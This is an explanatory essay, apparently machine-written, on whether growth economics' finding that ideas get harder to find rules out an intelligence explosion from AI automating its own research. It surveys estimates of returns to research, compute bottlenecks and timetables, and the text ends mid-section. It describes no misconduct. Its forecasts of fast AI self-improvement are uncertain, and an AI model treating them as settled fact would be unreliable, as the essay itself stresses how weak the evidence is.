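# "Ideas are getting harder to find" as an objection to AI self-improvement

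## Why steady progress has needed ever more research, 1995 to 2020

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people can, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The objection from growth economics is that ideas are getting harder to find. Each improvement may supply more or better researchers (AI systems, in Good's scenario), but the next improvement also takes more research than the last. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of making further discoveries, and Good's argument does not establish that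 it would.

Economists came to the subject through a different puzzle: why countries that employ ever more scientists don't grow ever faster.

### The idea production function

In the growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its number of researchers. Double the researchers and growth doubles, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, since research had expanded enormously while growth stayed roughly where it was. Charles Jones kept Romer's framework and changed the equation for how research turns into technology, now known as the idea production function:

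dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually take it to be total factor productivity (TFP), roughly the output from a given quantity of labour and capital. For a single technology, it might be the number of transistors on a chip. The left side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per year. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ represents the duplication effect. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output at any given moment. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies their output by only about 1.4, because they partly repeat each other's work.

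The exponent β measures the net fishing-out effect. Early researchers make the easiest discoveries, as the first people at a pond catch the easy fish, but those discoveries also give later researchers better instruments and more to build on. At β = 0, a fixed research staff can keep technology growing by a constant percentage every year. At β = 1, the same staff adds a constant amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Above 1, the yearly amount also shrinks.

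Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Romer's model is the case λ = 1 and β = 0, where A drops out of the right side of the equation. If β is above 0 and research effort stays constant, technology keeps improving, but every doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. An initial growth rate g then falls to g / (1 + βgt) after t years, so it halves after 1/(βg) years. For an economy growing at 1.5% a year with β near 3, the growth rate would halve in a little over two decades.

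Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep rising, so that L^λ grows as fast as A^β. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, and it is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Semi-endogenous growth is the theory that long-run growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing.

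On this theory, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population in the long run, but the long run can be far off. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) estimated that population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% a year by which American incomes have grown since 1950. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people in research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can continue forever. A β above 0 also doesn't by itself mean that growth slows. A short forum essay, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them, and that growth has mostly accelerated over history.

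### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Testing whether β is above 0 requires data over time on both progress and research effort for the same technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) collected both for computer chips, crops, medicine, firms and the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measure research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If Romer's assumption held, this ratio would stay constant.

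"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" generally measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The OECD notes in a review of the evidence that this isn't a count of actual researchers, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

The most famous result concerns Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a growth rate of 35% a year. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

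In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that research effort across the US economy has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity is TFP growth divided by research effort, so the rise in effort would have cut it by a factor of 23 even if growth had held steady. The remaining factor, a little under 2, comes from slower TFP growth. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

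Crops are a cleaner test than most products because an ear of corn is much the same as it was fifty years ago. Research productivity fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, both on a narrow measure that covers only breeding research and on a broader one that includes work on pesticides and fertilisers. Cotton is an exception on the broader measure, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year.

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares years of life saved with the number of clinical trials or publications on a disease. By this measure, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year for cancer as a whole, counting publications, and by as much as 10.1% a year for breast cancer, counting trials. But it rose substantially in two cancer categories between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and the paper allows that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

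The evidence on firms is broader but rougher. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded US firms that report research spending, and used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a stand-in for ideas, although a firm can also grow for other reasons, such as entering a new market. Across the samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, which means that a given rate of sales growth takes about 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier. They left out decades in which a firm shrank, which could have biased the result, but including those firms with growth set to a minimum of 1% hardly changed it.

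The table gives β for several of these cases, assuming λ = 1. The last column shows 2^β, the factor by which effort must rise each time A doubles to keep A growing at the same rate.

| Technology | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β | Effort needed after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | about −5% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
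| Corn yields, breeding research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times |
| Corn yields, broader research | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Cotton yields, broader research | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.5 times |
| Listed firms (sales) | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |

The working paper put β for the economy at 3.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports the published figure, 3.1, which corresponds to an r of about 0.32. For chips, r is 5.

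The assumption that λ = 1 matters little here, because when growth is steady, the two series determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5, the estimate of β would also halve, and the extra effort needed after a doubling, 2^(1/r), would still be 8.6 times for the economy and 1.15 times for chips.

### Why the famous case is the mild one

Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet among the cases where β is positive they show by far the weakest fishing-out effect. Research effort on chips still rose a lot because the technology improved so fast. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If each doubling raises the required effort by a factor of 1.15, 21 doublings multiply it by about 18, which is the increase Bloom and colleagues found. TFP, growing at 1.5% a year, takes about 46 years to double, but that one doubling requires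 8.6 times the research.

If research effort were frozen, the equation for constant L implies that the growth rate of chip density would halve in about 14 years and the growth rate of TFP in about 21. But chips would become 32 times as dense in those 14 years, while TFP would rise by only a quarter over its 21 years.

So the steep fall in research productivity for chips mostly reflects how much research people chose to do. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips, which are useful in nearly every industry, grew so quickly that it was worth paying for the extra researchers. The parameter β measures how much harder problems get with each step of progress, not with each year, so the 18-fold figure doesn't measure it.

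### Disputes over the finding

Some critics object to using exponential growth as the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notice of the paper called this odd. After 25 doublings, a chip is some 32 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the notice found it unsurprising that adding another 32 million times the original density takes more people than adding the first multiple did. The economist Matt Clancy illustrates the same worry with a cook in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of the evidence in What's New Under the Sun. If the cook invents one new recipe a year, the stock grows by 10% a year when there are ten recipes and by 1% when there are a hundred, even though inventing a recipe hasn't become any harder.

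Clancy has two answers. First, the growth models that Bloom and colleagues set out to test already assume that a fixed quantity of research resources yields a fixed number of innovations. In these models the resources also improve with the economy, as computers get faster and knowledge deepens. Under plausible assumptions, that improvement lets a constant number of researchers sustain exponential growth, but this prediction failed. Second, people are used to a steady percentage rate and care about it, and sustaining it does take more and more effort.

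The estimates also provide an answer to the objection about linear growth. The cooks are the case β = 1, where constant research effort yields improvements of a constant absolute size. Chips did far better, and each effective researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as one did in 1971. The economy did worse, with β around 3, which means that even improvements of a fixed absolute size are becoming harder to achieve, as Jones pointed out in 2021. The objection therefore has real force for chips but very little for TFP.

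Another criticism is that the studies measure the wrong output. Much crop research aims at resistance to pests or drought, which may never show up in an average year's yield. Clancy grants this but doubts that the effect is large enough to explain the measured fall in research productivity. Research effort on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research that raises yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. For chips, the share of research devoted to fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Research surely shifted toward other goals to some extent, but a shift that large is hard to believe.

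A more serious rival explanation keeps Romer's assumption but applies it to each product separately. Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), proposed that a larger economy may spread its research over a greater variety of products. Total research then rises, but research per product stays level, and so does growth. On this view, the country needs more researchers because it has more products to improve, not because any one product has become harder to improve. *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory* reports American data from 1964 to 2001 that fit this explanation. The total number of research workers rose, but the number per establishment, a rough proxy for a product line, showed no long-run trend.

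This is why Bloom and colleagues studied single products. Corn is one product line and transistor density is one kind of progress, and in both cases research rose many times over without faster improvement. Research also rose within individual firms, by 2.4% to 8.8% a year depending on the sample. Bloom and colleagues concede that all the additional research may have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones at the same rate. They think this unlikely, since nothing in existing growth models explains why that number would stay constant as the population grew. The case studies seem to refute the product-line account for chips and corn. They are weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, where β = 3.1 could still reflect both harder problems and a growing number of them.

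The newest challenge concerns how ideas turn into growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) compares 45 years of patenting by all US firms with research inputs. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms that patented more also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship stayed fairly steady over the decades. But firms' growth after allowing for their patents declined. The Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reaches a similar conclusion, that ideas may have become harder to sell.

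A patent is a legal unit, though, and an office can grant more patents even if each contains less than before. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, and they admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Both results can be right. If so, part of the 3.1 reflects difficulty in turning inventions into output, and research itself is getting harder more slowly than that figure implies. None of this applies to chips, where the output is a physical count.

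The weak point in the chip estimate is its measure of research effort. An early draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (January 2017) put the increase in researchers at 75-fold rather than 18-fold. Because the increase is spread over 43 years, using the larger figure would raise β only from about 0.2 to about 0.3.

The economy-wide estimate is even less certain. Erdil and colleagues refitted the American data for 1948 to 2014 with a statistical model that allows for random shocks. TFP and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, and for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. The fit could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that λ is zero and the measured research had no effect on productivity. We can't tell from two smooth upward curves whether one drives the other, but there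 are good reasons from outside the data to think that research does drive technology. Assuming it does, Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, close to the 0.32 of Bloom and colleagues.

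## What changes when the technology does its own research, 2017 to 2024

In every case that Bloom and colleagues measured, the extra researchers came from outside the technology, through more graduates and bigger budgets. Better corn, for example, doesn't produce more corn breeders. AI research differs because better AI can add to the supply of researchers. If new software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles without any new hires. This is the main reply to the objection, and it holds even if ideas do get harder to find.

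Something similar once happened with people. For most of history, better technology fed a larger population, which then had more ideas. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) cites a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that growth over the past million years had sped up roughly in proportion to population. That link has since broken because rich countries don't turn their extra income into more children, but AI could restore it.

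### When growth speeds up

Suppose AI systems do all the research. Research effort L is then the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by their software efficiency, A:

L = C · A

Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, only the last factor changes. Each improvement then raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, lowers it if λ is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1, which can happen even with β well above 0. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, had already made the same substitution in models of AI labour speeding up Moore's Law.

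The doubling figures from Bloom and colleagues illustrate the condition. With λ = 1, each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce and multiplies the effort needed for steady growth by 2^β. For chips the required factor is only 1.15, so if better chips were all that research needed, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings would then fit into less than two and a half times the length of the first, which is hyperbolic growth. For the US economy the required factor is 8.6, so each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. Listed firms, at 2.1, are almost exactly at the dividing line of 2.

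Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a series would actually reach infinity, and expects real limits to take over first. The equation could still describe a great many doublings before then.

r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how quickly that happens. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. If r is 5 and λ is 0.4, the factor is 0.80, a much gentler acceleration than the 0.57 that λ = 1 would give. We can infer r from steady historical growth, but not λ, which makes the pace of acceleration hard to predict. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an extreme possibility in which the growth rate approaches a ceiling however many researchers there are, perhaps because some experiments must follow others. Automating research would then bring growth up to the ceiling sooner, but it wouldn't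 cause an explosion.

If r is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress continues and slows down less than it would with a fixed human staff, because β − λ replaces β in the formula for the slowdown. At the economy's β of 3.1, and with λ = 1, the growth rate of TFP would halve in about 32 years instead of 21. If compute, C, grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r/(1−r) times that rate. This is half the growth rate of compute when r is one third, and nearly five times it when r is 0.83. Progress can therefore be very fast with r a little below 1, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

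The number of researchers could also jump sharply at the start. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

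These calculations use exponents from human research, and research done by AI might have better ones. As research has drawn in a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that correcting for this decline in ability raises the economy's r from about one third to three fifths. Larger AI systems might also coordinate better than many separate people (a higher λ), or consider combinations of ideas too large for one human mind (a lower β). Both of these effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

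The derivation also treats A only as efficiency, so a higher A means more researchers of the same ability. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also make each researcher smarter. But the equation could also overestimate progress, because it leaves out experimental compute, which better software may do little to increase.

### Tasks that stay slow

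The equation L = C · A assumes that AI can do every part of research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examined what happens when it can't. They treat AI as a further stage in the long history of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Their main worry comes from Baumol's cost disease. As some activities become very productive, the ones that don't improve absorb a growing share of spending. Growth may then depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

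In their model the tasks are complements, so abundance in one can't make up for scarcity in another. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady and exponential. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without explosive growth, which fits the historical record fairly well. Fully automating both goods production and research, however, could make growth explosive.

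Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much such slow tasks, or "weak links", matter. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can replace another. They use σ = 0.3. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, their rough allowance for cognitive work, would then raise output by a little under a fifth.

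The same formula can be applied to research itself. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks making up 95% of research costs and made no difference to the other 5%. With σ = 0.3, effective research effort would rise about 3.6-fold and then stop rising. Growth would jump, but the fishing-out effect would bring it back to its old rate once A had risen by a factor of 3.6^r. By then, software would be about three times as efficient as before if r = 0.83, while the chip value of r = 5 would give a roughly 600-fold improvement. Slow tasks and harder ideas thus make each other worse, because growth can't last without rising research effort when ideas get harder to find, and slow tasks stop that effort from rising.

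In theory, partial automation can even reduce growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a model, from the appendix to the published version of Aghion and colleagues' work, in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one. Faster innovation in that stage shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other, so firms invest less and growth falls. This result depends on how markets reward invention, and may have little bearing on a single AI company improving its own systems.

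### Why Charles Jones expects a slow acceleration

Jones wrote down the equation behind the objection, helped measure how much harder ideas have become to find, and co-wrote the 2017 paper on automation. He does not argue that harder ideas will stop AI from accelerating growth. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) describes an economy that must keep running faster just to maintain 2% growth, then adds, "A.I. could help!"

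In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from January 2026, Jones (2026) is cautious for another reason. He calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to delay it. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone must still decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reaches the same conclusion and adds land, natural resources and political change as possible bottlenecks.

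In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, his slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones (2026) describes a "business as usual" scenario in which the great inventions of the past kept growth from slowing, and AI is merely the next one. He calls this scenario pessimistic but possible. It implies, without saying so directly, that ideas are getting harder to find.

Jones and Tonetti's model sets λ = 1 and β = 3, so ideas get much harder to find and r is only one third. Growth still explodes once machines can do every task. In a version where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income reaches infinity around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a version with the same β where automation continues at the pace of the wider business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

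Jones and Tonetti also restate their condition for an explosion in terms of observable quantities: the speed of automation, the strength of the weak links, how fast people improve at their tasks, and current growth. The restated condition does not include β, the assumed difficulty of finding ideas, so once the model fits past growth, β no longer affects whether future growth is slow or explosive. Jones is cautious about an explosion because slow tasks hold back growth.

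Growth can explode in this model with r at one third, even though the condition derived above requires r to exceed 1, because machines also produce goods, including more machines. Better technology raises output, part of the output becomes new capital, and some of that capital does research. Erdil and colleagues give the condition for a simple economy of this kind as r + α > 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. With r = 0.25, α has to be above 0.75. Today capital's share of income, the usual estimate of α, is about a third. Full automation would push it towards 1, and Trammell and Korinek put it at 95% even if land and other fixed resources kept 5% of income. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore a much weaker obstacle to an automated economy than to software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

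### How strong are the returns in software?

For software alone, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. Tom Davidson introduced this parameter to AI forecasting in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated r by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of its research inputs.

Estimating r by dividing output growth by input growth works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can badly mislead in a young field. If a field improves every year with a constant research staff, input growth is zero and the estimate of r is infinite, even if each improvement is harder than the last. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the whole idea production function to data, and the best data they found came from chess.

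Contributors to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, regularly measure how much stronger each new version is. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into software efficiency by asking how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain. Doubling efficiency corresponds to about 99 points of Elo, the standard chess rating. Their 255 measurements begin in 2013. They measured research effort by counting the tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform.

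They then searched for the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely, allowing for random variation and sudden leaps. Stockfish had made one such leap in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network for judging positions. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15 and points to a slowdown. On the same data, the shortcut would have given 2.4, which points to an explosion, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%.

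An r of 0.83 implies only a mild slowdown, though. With λ = 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, so after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, a doubling would take about four times as long as at the start. With the fitted values of λ and β, each doubling would take only 6% longer, and after ten doublings, a doubling would take less than twice as long as at the start. If research effort stayed constant, the same fitted values would make each doubling take 39% longer. In this case, AI labour would offset most but not all of the fishing-out effect.

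The threshold is also only a little more than one standard error above the estimate, so the chess data can't exclude r above 1. Unlike the data for the US economy, they do show a link between testing and progress (p = 0.004). But developers may run more tests when the program looks easier to improve, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. The tests are also computer experiments, whereas an AI workforce would supply hours of thought, so it is uncertain how far the chess result applies to such a workforce.

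For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. The fields include SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval for r |
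|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians for r are above 1, but one growth figure isn't enough to estimate λ, β and the amount of random variation separately. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the prior, which gave r a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The linear programming result is still close to this prior. The computer vision and reinforcement learning results are more informative, with over three quarters of the probability on r being above 1.

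Only the SAT solvers have an interval entirely above 1, and their growth figure is the least reliable. Erdil and colleagues derived it from the two-year doubling of Moore's Law and a remark in a study that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

Even so, all of these central estimates are more than three times the 0.25 that the same researchers found for the US economy, which is a strong reason not to apply the economy-wide figure to software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the researchers' summary, gives most weight to chess and calls it weak evidence against an explosion, but finds it "very plausible" that returns in software exceed 1. Both judgements seem fair, because the chess estimate is better but describes a single program, and two of the other fields are much closer to modern AI.

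The computer vision figure tracks how much compute it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure tracks how much experience a system needs in order to learn. But in L = C · A, the workforce multiplies when AI researchers that are already trained take less compute to run. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither measure is an exact match, so r = 1 isn't strictly the dividing line for either field.

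## Estimates from AI research and the dispute over compute, 2025

Chess programs and logic solvers are only distantly related to the language models that might one day automate AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate r for AI software as a whole by comparing how fast it has improved with how fast its research workforce has grown.

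Eth and Davidson's best evidence is again image recognition, where they adopt the median r of 1.4 from Erdil and colleagues. They add that preliminary work at Epoch AI estimated an r at least as high for language models. They also make a rougher estimate for algorithms of every kind. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson rightly warn against relying on this figure, since the same shortcut badly overstated r for Stockfish.

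These estimates cover only efficiency. AI also improves through fine-tuning and through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Eth and Davidson think that counting these gains could double r, and that counting new abilities might double it again, so their best guess is an r between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress came while computing power was growing fast, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if AI did all the research on fixed hardware. The adjustments are largely guesswork, and any one of them could move r across the threshold of 1.

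Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software doubles in the first month after full automation. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined.

Eth and Davidson also consider the months it takes to train a new system. If developers used part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run, so that each run took 10% less time than the last, an endless series starting with a two-month run would fit into 20 months. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

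r can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, subtract a constant from r every time software doubles, so that r reaches 0 at the limit. Their median starting value is 1.2, and they guess that the limit lies 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. With these numbers, r would fall below 1 a sixth of the way there, after software had improved between 10-fold and about 460-fold.

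### From paper counts to a tenfold speed-up

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a more formal estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They applied the statistical method of Erdil and colleagues to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using publications in each field to measure research effort. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below it.

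Publications are a weak measure of effort because ideas cross from one field to another. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision. A count of language papers misses the computer vision researchers who worked on them. The true r is higher than the estimate if research outside the counted field grew more slowly than research inside it, and lower if it grew faster. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

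Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turned these estimates into a timetable. Their co-authors include Eth and Davidson, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and hence an r of about 1.39. With fixed compute and AI doing all the research, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, they add up the shrinking intervals:

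4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas the duplication effect should keep λ at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill call their exponents unrealistic and blame the data, which aren't sufficient to estimate λ and β separately. They hope the ratio between them is still about right.

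If it is, β falls along with λ, and the acceleration is weaker. If β really is 1.01, setting λ to 1 removes the acceleration. The table shows the same calculation for each case.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
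| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | never |

Keeping r fixed is the better correction, which makes 23 months or more a fairer reading of the evidence than 17.

The timetable also leaves out any sudden influx of AI researchers when research is automated. Davidson and Houlden guess that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, which would shorten all these times in proportion. But the calculation also assumes that the new researchers never run short of computers for their experiments, and the strongest counter-argument disputes that assumption.

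### If research also needs experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or running models for users. Better software can let more automated researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, but it doesn't add the chips they need to test their ideas.

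A simple way to include this is to make research effort a product of experimental compute, K, and labour, L:

research effort = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε is the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by 1%. In a competitive market, it should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives a share of 0.59. Ho and Whitfill get 0.75 after adjusting for stock paid to staff and for employees outside research, but they use 0.67.

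They then estimate r from the growth of OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025, without counting papers. In continuously compounded terms, software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year (threefold), compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). Dividing output growth by the weighted growth of the inputs gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This r applies when compute and labour grow together. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, progress depends on (1 − ε) · r, which is about 0.32. The same correction lowers the publication-based estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest, 1.9, would stay above 1 only if compute's share were below 47%, but that share is 59% even in the unadjusted budget.

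The estimate of 0.96 may be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing resources have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise r. But r would have to exceed 3 before the correction for fixed compute to be above 1 after it.

The correction is so severe because it holds compute fixed. If the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI researchers both kept growing at a rate of 1.3 a year, then under the same equation with r = 0.96, growth in software efficiency would settle at about sixfold a year, compared with threefold now. A shortage of experiments could therefore prevent an explosion if the chip supply were fixed, but still allow AI to roughly double the pace of software progress while the supply keeps growing.

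### Can researchers replace experiments?

The product formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is exactly 1. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the original condition, r above 1, applies again. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of experiments eventually caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

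Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 yearly observations run from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's cover the whole period. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by shifting their spending towards compute, then compute and researchers would look like substitutes.

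They did shift, and when Whitfill and Wu treat raw compute as the input, they get a σ of 2.58. But the largest training runs grew so much that a near-frontier experiment from 2016 would have been tiny by 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore try another version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because each one needed so much more compute. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

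Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That report is hard to reconcile with the reporting behind Epoch AI's summary, according to which experiments used most of OpenAI's compute that year. Using the wrong constant ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would. A constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they admit that the frontier version "could be badly wrong" as a result. In the raw-compute version, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices another way.

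The key question in this dispute is whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Recent theory hasn't settled it either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour, and leaves experimental compute to future research.

### Software gains that depend on scale

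Compute may also have contributed to past software progress in a way that input figures don't measure. An earlier study estimated that the efficiency of training language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total.

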